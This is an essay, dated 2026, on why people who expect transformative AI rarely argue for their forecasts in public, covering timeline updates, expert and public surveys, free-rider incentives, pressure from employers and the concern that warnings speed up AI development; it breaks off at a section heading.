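# Arguing in Public for Forecasts of Transformative AI

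## What the forecasts say and who believes them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people who work on AI expect it within years, and some of them think it will bring a risk of catastrophe along with economic upheaval. Few of them argue for this view to the general public. Researchers, economists, campaigners and critics of the industry disagree about whether they should, and in what terms.

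The idea long predates today's systems. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which a colleague published in 1958, that accelerating technical progress seemed to be heading for a break in human history. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge turned the remark into a prediction in 1983. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a warning in *Superintelligence* (2014), which influential people read. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a short statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded with proposals for global governance.

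Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, so a highly capable system that nobody used would not count. Forecasts vary considerably with the definition used. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 tournament among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. They gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or bring about some equally deep transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of a year of world economic growth above 15%, another common test of transformative AI.

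A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. It is best stated as a spread of probabilities over dates, because a single year can mislead. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario that reached superintelligence in 2027. That year was their mode, the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they thought superintelligence was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later, and in November 2025 they added a note to the page to clarify this.

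### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, revises its dates every few months, and its revision of 10 November 2026 was abrupt. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. Roughly, this is an AI that a company would rather keep, while firing all its human researchers, than have the world's best human team and no AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

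They changed their forecast because of a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it) and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They then kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, added several simple extrapolations, and got typical dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. That is a large revision to base on one report, especially since its 80% figure was a guess.

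Other people who follow the subject closely shifted their forecasts in the same direction, though mostly by less. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a roundup of reactions dated 18 November, puts the probability of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

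Published forecasts of transformative AI soon become outdated. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that post is now out of date too. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years, but it judged none of the forecasts especially reliable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%.

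### Who shares them

The heads of the AI companies have made the boldest public forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, from late 2025, collects several. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at Davos that year that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive before Donald Trump's presidential term ended.

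Gizmodo contrasted these with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and reported that the experts gave rapid progress by 2030 only a 23% chance. The 23% was actually the share of the panel that the experts expected to choose "rapid progress", at the end of 2030, as the best description of where AI stood, not the probability they gave to rapid progress itself. The organisers revised their report after a critic explained the error, according to a note beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The correction does not change the panel's broader view. The experts expected AI to be about as important as electricity by 2040, but disagreed widely about how fast it would get there.

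Forecasts of economic growth differ the most. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen estimates, made between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.07 percentage points. The International Monetary Fund estimates 0.2 for Europe, and Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5. The highest estimate, 30, comes from a model by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, May 2026) still gave the range as 0.1 to 30%.

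The disagreement is partly between insiders and economists, but twelve of the fourteen figures are below three points, and the two outliers are not quite forecasts. The higher one comes from the Epoch model, which produces 30% growth under some reasonable settings. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, said he did not personally predict that rate over the next ten years. The other, 18, comes from two economists, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who worked out what would follow if machines automated all work within twenty years. So a good part of the well-known gap is between predictions and calculations of what would happen under particular assumptions.

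For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies, 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. All four groups gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy, both overall and assuming rapid progress. "Rapid" meant AI that surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them.

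| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid | Labour force participation in 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The groups' median forecasts are close together, and forecasts vary far more within each group than the medians do between groups. The AI experts clearly differ only in their forecast of growth under rapid progress, and even that forecast, 5.3%, is far below 30%. It is odder that the economists, when told to suppose that machines beat people at most things, still expect growth of a kind the United States has seen before, because electricity and the personal computer took decades to show up in productivity. They expect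 unemployment of about 6% in that scenario, while Amodei has suggested 10 to 20% within five years.

The big gap is between a few prominent voices (chief executives, the AI Futures Project) and nearly everyone else, including the AI company staff who answered the survey. This doesn't fit well with the simple view that insiders know something the public does not. But the people who answered may not be representative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. The 27 AI company staff who answered are too few to represent the industry. The answers also predate METR's report by at least eight months.

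Cunningham holds that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ over whether very capable AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues dispute this too, finding that most of the variation in long-run forecasts comes from different beliefs about what capable AI would do to an economy. If they are right, advocates can't persuade the public just by showing what AI will be able to do, as Cunningham's view would suggest, because a listener can accept all of that and still expect life to go on much as before. Economists may be changing their views on AI's economic effects. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Ben Casselman of *The New York Times*, who found them less dismissive of the threat to jobs than they used to be, though most still saw little evidence of disruption.

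*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of a random sample of Swedes, which is a better guide to the wider public's views than volunteers from an online panel. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 people responded, about a quarter of those invited. Of these, 83% expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, 41% expected it to cause a major rise in unemployment, and 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Only 28% thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as people, and they tended to place this more than twenty years away. The 34% and 28% figures seem inconsistent, since a machine that escapes human control would presumably be good at most jobs, and they suggest that many respondents had no settled picture of the technology. The survey is also two years old, which is a long time in AI.

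### Written for people who already agree

Believers have still written a great deal, but mostly on specialist forums and blogs, in essays by company heads, and in private briefings for officials. The November update is typical. It discusses "research taste" and "uplift per unit of ECI" (a benchmark index), and someone who does not already follow the subject will not get far. Fisher and Severini observe that the people they call transformationalists largely assume that AGI could come soon and alter society, which is the claim an outsider would want to hear argued.

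There are exceptions. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. More than 100,000 people signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Such statements reach the public, but they offer only a conclusion and a list of names. "Limited public argument" refers to the lack of reasons set out for people who share none of the assumptions and have no cause to trust the signatories.

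### What publicity might change

Arguing publicly for these forecasts could succeed in at least four ways. It could increase attention, or how much people notice the subject, as measured by searches, news coverage or unprompted mentions in surveys. It could increase recognition, the belief that a large disruption is under way or coming. It could also increase policy support, meaning agreement with a specific measure, or lead to political action by voters, parties and governments.

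Public attention to AGI can grow without more people recognizing it as a real possibility. According to Fisher and Severini, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress in 2024 that public and policy discussions often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy. People who hold that view have already heard of AGI, and more coverage may only give them more to dismiss as marketing.

People can also share a forecast and disagree about policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, reports that 57% of the public and 14% of the economists supported a job guarantee, although the two groups had similar expectations for the economy. The survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show whether a person's policy views would change if their forecast did.

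Support does not always lead to action. Some 72% of the economists favoured retraining workers who lose jobs to automation, but they gave the policy a 10% chance of being adopted. Officials can also act before the public is convinced, as Guterres did in 2023 when he made his proposals in response to a statement by experts. If a campaign doubles news coverage, that is therefore evidence that it drew attention, but not that it changed beliefs, support or action. A poll that finds majorities for regulation may be weak evidence that those supporters expect anything drastic to happen.

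People who have considered whether to speak publicly about these forecasts disagree, and their views depend only partly on their timelines. One explanation for why people stay silent is that the speaker would bear the personal consequences while everyone shared the benefit. Some think restraint is right in principle, because forecasts this uncertain could mislead the public or speed up the race they warn about. Others say that experts who expect an upheaval have a duty to say so plainly. Others would start with the harms AI causes now, which people can see and existing laws can cover. Some critics think the forecasts are hype, and that publicising them mainly helps companies selling AI.

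## Why speaking out does not pay the individual

Someone who persuades the public to prepare for transformative AI helps everyone but receives almost none of the benefit. They alone do the months of work and risk damaging their career. Economists call this a free-rider problem, in which people leave a job to others when they would enjoy the result whether or not they helped. Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), writing about unions and lobbies, and it applies to public argument with little change.

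### A cost to one, a benefit to all

Let p be the chance that one person's speaking out changes the outcome, b that person's own share of the benefit, B the benefit to everybody, and c the private cost. The person gains from speaking only if

p × b > c

while society gains if

p × B > c.

The benefit to society (B) can be hundreds of millions of times larger than the benefit to the speaker (b), so speaking out would often be well worth it for society but a loss for the speaker.

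Here is an example with invented numbers. An American researcher could spend a few months writing and giving interviews, which would cost her $20,000 in lost income and damaged prospects. This would give her a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about a policy worth $100 billion to the country's roughly 340 million people, or about $290 each. The expected benefit to the country is $100,000, five times the cost, but her own expected benefit is about three hundredths of a cent. Even if she were certain to succeed, she would give up $20,000 to receive about $290.

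Existential risk raises b, because her own life is at stake, but not by enough to change the result. Suppose (again inventing the numbers) that the policy would cut her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and that she values her life at $10 million. Her share of the benefit is now $100,000, but a one-in-a-million chance of securing it is worth only ten cents. She would need a better than one-in-five chance of deciding the matter to make speaking out worthwhile. Hardly anyone has that much influence, though some people have far more than others and far less to lose. Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and famous when he left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. An unknown 28-year-old engineer with a mortgage has a much smaller p and a much bigger c.

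The model also assumes that people are selfish. If the researcher in the first example gave each stranger's gain more than a fifth of the weight she gives her own, she would speak. Many people who worry about AI say they care about strangers much more than that, and some chose their careers for that reason. The free-rider problem can't fully explain why they stay quiet. They must also think that p is very small, or that speaking could do harm.

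The cost depends on whether the forecast comes true, too, and here the payoffs are lopsided.

| | The upheaval comes | The upheaval does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke out | Some credit, but the speaker has to live through the upheaval like everyone else | A dated mistake that anyone can quote |
| Stayed silent | Little blame, because most others were silent too | Nothing lost, and a name for good sense |

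Staying silent is safe whether or not transformative AI arrives. John Maynard Keynes made the same point about investors in 1936, when he observed that failing along with everyone else hurts a person's reputation less than succeeding in an unconventional way. AI forecasters can also be right about the upheaval and still look foolish over the date. *AI 2027* needed an added note to explain what its date meant, and a critic in a hurry will not read it. Forecasters can protect themselves by leaving out the date, but the warning is then hard to refute and fairly useless to anyone who has to plan.

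The credit in the top left cell is sometimes large. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year sketch of AI up to 2026, and its accuracy is a large part of why people paid attention to *AI 2027* and why a Senate subcommittee heard him this September. But he built his reputation among people who already followed the subject, and it took years.

### Status and suspicion

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about the culture of San Francisco's AI industry, has described "doomer" as the lowest-status label a person can carry in Silicon Valley. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, she said the insult is used mainly in start-ups and venture capital, where people believe technological progress is good. She said it is less effective inside the leading AI companies, which employ many people whom outsiders would call doomers. In Washington she found it "extremely effective",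 because investors and officials on the political right had tied concern about AI safety to "woke" regulation of speech.

People get called doomers more for what they conclude from a forecast than for the forecast itself. Sun also describes a fashion for what she calls vice signalling, and one of her examples is Mechanize, a start-up whose slogan is about automating all human labour. Its founders are forecasting an enormous upheaval, yet nobody in that crowd calls them doomers for it. The label goes to people who conclude that someone should slow down or regulate. So people in the industry can talk about transformative AI quite freely as long as they welcome it.

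Sun has also been holding hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading companies. She asks what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and does not think about AI much. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea what to say and did not expect many jobs to be left. She calls this a "quiet consensus" that mass job displacement will come within a few years. She said it was also not uncommon for researchers to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10%.

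This is the best first-hand description of the gap between private and public talk, but it is one journalist's impression of people she could reach, some of them her friends. It also conflicts with the better-sampled survey by Karger and colleagues. The median AI company employee in that survey, like the median respondent in every other group, expected labour force participation to fall only slightly, by about as much as an ageing population would cause anyway. The survey included too few company employees to refute Sun. But people who agree to talk to a journalist for an hour about the fate of 17-year-olds may be unusually worried about it, and "consensus" looks too strong.

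Journalists who take the forecasts seriously face suspicion from their own colleagues. When Sun writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether the claim is just marketing, and want her to add a caveat. She attributes this to cryptocurrency, whose promoters promised to replace the financial system and left reporters feeling misled. According to Sun, senior media figures have also dismissed Tarbell fellows, journalists whose AI reporting a nonprofit supports, as "Anthropic shills". She responds by asking experts with no financial stake about the same claim, and takes it more seriously if they agree. This is sensible, but it helps the journalist more than it helps the engineer, who still has a financial stake.

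Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leadership on its readiness for AGI until October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he left partly because people often dismiss urgent claims about AI progress as hype when they come from industry. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from those with a financial conflict of interest, and admitted that his own analysis had probably been biased.

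Leaving doesn't always solve the problem. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, published a warning about superintelligence that spread widely. Fortune (2026) quoted Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, objecting that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on anyone and had revealed nothing that wasn't public. Another critic expected such generalities to frighten people and produce "terrible policy". A former employee in this position may breach a confidentiality agreement if he gives specifics, but if he sticks to generalities, reporters tell him there is no story.

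### What employers allow

For a time, people leaving OpenAI stood to lose money if they kept the freedom to criticize it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the company had been pressing departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from ever disparaging it and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who worked there before he wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

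Within days of the publicity, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then dropped the clause and released former employees from it, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual. But ordinary confidentiality rules stayed in place, and some fear of speaking out remained. The following month, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

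Brundage made the milder complaint that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He added that some limits were reasonable in a company and that he had helped write OpenAI's. In a separate post, quoted by Business Insider, he mentioned a feeling among staff that "speaking up has big costs".

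A year later there were reports of a similar dispute over economics. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) says that Tom Cunningham, the economist who compared fourteen forecasts of AI's effect on growth, left OpenAI's economic research team that September, and that at least one colleague also left. In a farewell message he wrote that the team was torn between doing research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Unnamed sources said OpenAI had grown wary of publishing work on job losses and preferred to publish good news, such as a finding that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but, as the leading developer, also had to take responsibility for outcomes.

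eWeek is relaying another outlet's anonymous sources for all of this, and two departures from one team are not many, but the episode fits what Brundage wrote under his own name. Cunningham has since joined METR, where he works on measuring AI capabilities, including modelling AI systems that improve themselves, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. OpenAI did not end his career, but not every researcher who falls out with an employer over publication can count on a job like that.

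Employers differ in what they discourage. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) describes how the two companies had taken opposite public positions on job losses by May 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said repeatedly that AI could automate a large part of white-collar work, so an Anthropic engineer who says the same is agreeing with the chief executive. At OpenAI, the pressure was to sound calmer. In April, after attacks on industry leaders, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked his counterparts across the industry to tone down their rhetoric (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*).

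Amodei's position protects his staff from criticism from him, but not from others. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in order to capture its regulators. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, called chief executives who play up job losses "extremely destructive" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). A chief executive can withstand such criticism more easily than a junior researcher can.

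### Acting on the belief instead

People who expect an upheaval can make more money by buying shares, starting a company or taking a job that pays in equity than by arguing for their belief. They keep whatever they earn this way, while the benefits of arguing go to everyone. The cost of speaking out therefore includes what they could have earned in the same time, and it is highest for those with the strongest beliefs and the best technical skills.

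Sun thinks this is already drawing people away from independent work. Many young workers told her they wanted a job at a leading AI company because they feared being stuck in a "permanent underclass" once labour stopped paying. She admits the phrase is partly an edgy joke. But a friend of hers, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley, estimated that half her cohort were graduating early to join AI companies, and Sun has watched independent writers and policy advocates join them too. Once inside, they lose much of their value as advocates, because Sun thinks the public rightly sees anyone who does policy work or journalism from within an AI company as a shill.

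If this is common, then believing the forecasts tends to move people into jobs where they can't credibly argue for them. That would be a much stronger effect than ordinary free-riding. But Sun's evidence is a handful of acquaintances and one second-hand estimate. High salaries alone would also attract many of these people, even if none of them expected an upheaval.

She also reports a widespread sense that the path of technology is fixed. Researchers told her that if they or their company stopped, a competitor would carry on. In the model, this means p is zero, so even a perfect altruist has no reason to speak. The belief may be true, but it is convenient for someone with equity, so it isn't independent evidence that speaking is useless.

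Financial incentives sometimes favor speaking out. Someone who has already invested based on a forecast gains if others come to believe it, since they will bid up the price. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, successfully combined arguing for his forecast in public with profiting from it. In 2024 he published a long and widely read essay that predicted AGI by about 2027, and he started an investment fund based on the same thesis.

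### Do people hide what they think?

The economist Timur Kuran has a name for the gap between private and public opinion. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he defines preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. A person who takes a public position, on his account, cares about three things: what society ends up doing, how others will react, and the satisfaction of being honest. In a large society a single voice hardly affects the first. The choice therefore comes down to reputation against the discomfort of pretending, and if reputation wins for enough people, everybody gets a false picture of what everybody else thinks. Kuran's best-known example is Eastern Europe before 1989, where Communist governments seemed secure partly because so many citizens who disliked them pretended otherwise. (He explains the sudden collapse by thresholds: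 each person speaks once enough others have.)

The free-rider model alone predicts that almost no ordinary people will ever speak out. Kuran's third item, the satisfaction of expressing one's views honestly, helps explain why some do, since they get that satisfaction even if speaking changes nothing.

People already apply the term "preference falsification" to AI, but it fits imperfectly for two reasons. First, Kuran distinguishes falsification from self-censorship, which is more passive. A researcher who says nothing is self-censoring, while one who expects mass unemployment but tells a conference that AI will only ever assist workers is falsifying. Second, a timeline is a belief about the world, not a preference. Kuran calls misrepresenting what one believes or knows "knowledge falsification", which better fits most of what Sun describes.

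To show that people give different forecasts in public than in private, a researcher would have to compare answers from the same people, or comparable ones, in both settings. The researcher could ask AI company staff for the chance of mass job losses by 2030, and tell a random half that their names would appear beside their answers. If the named half gave clearly lower figures, that would be good evidence. A list experiment would protect people further. Half of the respondents would see four harmless statements, and the other half would see those four plus "I expect AI to eliminate most office jobs by 2030". Everyone would report only how many statements they agree with, and the difference between the two groups' averages would be an estimate of the share who hold the sensitive view. A researcher could also compare what people say with how they invest their savings.

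None of the evidence so far meets this standard. Sun kept all of her interviews off the record, so we can't tell from them what the same people would have said on the record. Karger and colleagues reported their results by group, so AI company employees could give forecasts without having to defend them personally in the press. Their forecasts were still mild, which is slight evidence against large-scale hiding. The clearest case of pretence that Sun mentions involves exaggerating concern rather than hiding it. She says that executives who don't much care about safety may act as if they do, because researchers care and the company wants to hire them. Social pressure inside an AI company could equally well lead a sceptical engineer to claim shorter timelines than she believes in.

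### Is the loss of credibility real?

Scientists in other fields have long worried that the public will trust them less if they take sides. John Kotcher and four colleagues tested this for climate scientists in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), an experiment they ran in the summer of 2014 with a nationally representative sample of 1,235 American adults (the sample size is from The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*).

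Each participant read a short biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The researchers varied only the post, which came in six versions. Wilson either

- described a recent finding about the climate,
- discussed the risks and impacts of climate change,
- set out the pros and cons of several policies,
- called for action without saying which,
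- called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants, or
- called for more nuclear power plants.

Participants then rated how credible they found Wilson and scientists in general. The credibility scale covered Wilson's competence, integrity and goodwill.

Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's rating, and Eos describes the drop as slight. The publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), says five of the six posts did no harm, but one of those five was the comparison post, which stated a finding without any advocacy. The release also suggests that the public objects when a scientist backs a specific policy. That doesn't fit the results very well, because the coal post was just as specific and did not lower his rating. Kotcher and his colleagues thought the issue might matter more than the act of taking a side. This seems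 the better reading, though a single unpopular policy is limited evidence.

Later work points the same way. In January 2025, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues had 996 Dutch adults read a short article by an invented professor on why gardens should have plants instead of paving (*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, 2026). Half read a version in which he also told readers to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own. These readers found him more credible overall, mostly because he seemed to care more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action. The same paper describes a 2021 study in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans wanted climate scientists to argue for specific policies. In that study, advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy.

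The fear therefore looks exaggerated for independent scientists, which fits Nate Soares's claim that people who speak about AI risk mistake their own discomfort for a bad reception. It is much less clear whether the same holds for AI researchers. Dr Wilson had nothing to gain in any version of the experiment if people believed him, but an engineer who owns part of an AI company may get richer if the public decides that AI is about to transform the world. An earlier study that van Sebille and colleagues cite found that a persuasive tone lowered trust when people had expected a neutral one, and that the drop disappeared if the scientist was open about his motives. Declaring one's shares might help in the same way, but nobody appears to have tried it with AI.

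The study also didn't test the most damaging outcome in the payoff table, in which a forecaster speaks out and the date then passes without incident. Participants saw one post from Wilson and answered the questions straight away. A call to limit emissions also can't fail the way a dated forecast can.

The evidence also has narrower limits. One of the experimenters pointed out in The Conversation that a Facebook post is easy to ignore, that participants never saw the interview itself, and that none of the posts was partisan. Wilson was an older white man who matched the stereotype of a scientist, which may have protected his credibility. Conservatives found him less credible whatever he wrote. Most of the harm that Sun and Brundage describe comes from colleagues, editors and employers. All of these studies measured the opinion of the general public, so they don't show whether an employer would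 tolerate an engineer speaking out.

### When alarm pays

The incentives are not always against speaking out, and several warnings went viral in 2026. In February Matt Shumer, the founder of the AI company OtherSideAI, posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". According to SFist (2026), he compared that month to February 2020, when only a few people were worried about the coronavirus, and said that he was "no longer needed" for the technical part of his own job. The essay argued for a forecast of upheaval in plain language, to people outside the field, and it reached an enormous audience. As a founder, Shumer had no employer to offend, and a reputation for foresight would not hurt him.

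Coxon's warning in September did at least as well. But Lichtenberg (2026), in the rest of the headline of *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why so many others didn't. Very few people see the posts that fail, so two or three hits are a poor guide to what the next person should expect. Someone deciding whether to speak has to consider the typical result, which is probably that some colleagues read the post and nothing happens.

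Companies have their own reasons to make bold claims. Sun argues that for about five years the leading AI companies aimed their statements at investors, who wanted to hear that the technology would be enormous, and at researchers, many of whom wanted to hear that the company took the dangers seriously. The statements then reached everyone else through social media. This would explain why chief executives make the boldest forecasts in public, and why they so rarely argue for them, since investors and recruits already accepted the premises. Critics who say the warnings serve the companies' interests can also cite this account.

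Money is also available for people who argue for caution. Sun expects philanthropists to put billions of dollars into AI-related problems over the next few years, some of it from AI company staff who will soon become rich when their employers go public. She says there are not yet enough organisations to spend it. Independent policy and journalism jobs pay far less than AI companies do, so better salaries would lower c directly, at least for people who haven't already accepted company equity. But the new advocates would then depend on funders backed by AI wealth, and editors who now ask whether a claim is marketing would certainly ask about that funding.

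## Reasons of principle for saying less

Some people who expect transformative AI would say less in public even if speaking did them no harm. They fear that publicity would bring the technology sooner, that an early warning would make the public less likely to trust later ones, or that listeners would misunderstand them. Better salaries and stronger protection for whistleblowers wouldn't address these worries.

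### Drawing in builders

A warning about powerful AI is also an advertisement for it. Anyone who hears that AI could soon be strong enough to endanger humanity also learns that it could make its owner rich or decide a war. If that draws more engineers, investors and governments into developing AI, the warning shortens the time left to make the technology safe.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, acted on a version of this fear. It worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In a research update, MIRI (2018) announced that most of its results would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

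MIRI saw no reliable way to tell in advance which safety insights might help someone build dangerous AI years later. It gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't exceed a known size. It makes nothing faster, and a safety insight of this kind would be harmless to publish. An insight more like probability theory might be dangerous, because probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can run an image classifier without thinking much about probability. MIRI's researchers also said they thought more freely at closed retreats, because otherwise they tended to flinch from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous.

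MIRI's argument for secrecy gives little support to silence about forecasts. Its policy covered technical results, and in the same update MIRI called well-targeted outreach highly valuable, saying only that plenty of other people were already doing it. MIRI offered analogies, but no case of a safety result that had sped up an AI developer. It also noted that the danger would matter less if AGI was near, since a new theory would then have little time to influence how people built it. The argument is therefore weaker for people with shorter timelines.

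The founding of OpenAI, a major new builder, is a better case because it did follow a warning, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Technology predictions* and other blog posts from early 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic, and asked governments to regulate the technology. On 25 May he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange. By June he was suggesting that a public letter on regulation should wait until the new lab was running. OpenAI launched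 in December.

So two men who took the danger seriously started one of the companies that now lead the AI race. It is less clear how much the book is to blame. Altman later told Bloomberg that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort (Fortune, 2025), so his ambition may be as old as the book. Musk gave a different cause when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He traced the company to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). He also said that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its mission, so he had a motive to describe its origins as noble. But his emails from the time support his account of Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme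 mental stress".

Most likely, Bostrom helped persuade the founders that the stakes were enormous, and they acted on that concern by starting a company because they feared Google and believed nobody could stop AI. MIRI has a similar history. Its founders set it up in 2000 to achieve smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003.

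These cases support the acceleration argument, but they don't support keeping the public uninformed. The readers who went on to build something were wealthy, well connected and already interested in AI, so a forecast that circulated only among insiders would have reached them first. Saying less to everyone else would keep forecasts from voters who might object, but not from the people most likely to build.

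Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, addressed governments more directly. He argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that the state would end up running the AGI project. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the US government should not race (Harlan, *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). That November, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The timing suggests that Aschenbrenner may have hardened the rivalry between the two countries, but it had begun before his essay. The United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

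The argument that public warnings speed up AI development is much weaker than it was in 2015. Back then, a rich man could learn something new from a warning. Now chief executives announce at conferences that superintelligence is coming, and one more article adds very little to what a builder or a general has already heard. MIRI, which once kept its theorems private for fear of helping builders, now wants as many people as possible to hear the forecast. In its 2024 strategy update, it made policy and communication its top priorities and said that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected. A few months later it asked people who had "largely kept silent" about the risk to start talking to their friends and families. A change of mind about acceleration can explain this only partly, since MIRI had also lost hope that its research would succeed in time.

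A narrower version of the argument still holds. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a short post by a supporter of strong regulation, argues that talk of a dangerous technology can easily push governments to invest in it instead of keeping it from everyone. It proposes explaining existential risk better, since a government that sees AI as a decisive weapon has a reason to race, but much less of one if it believes nobody could control that weapon.

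### Crying wolf

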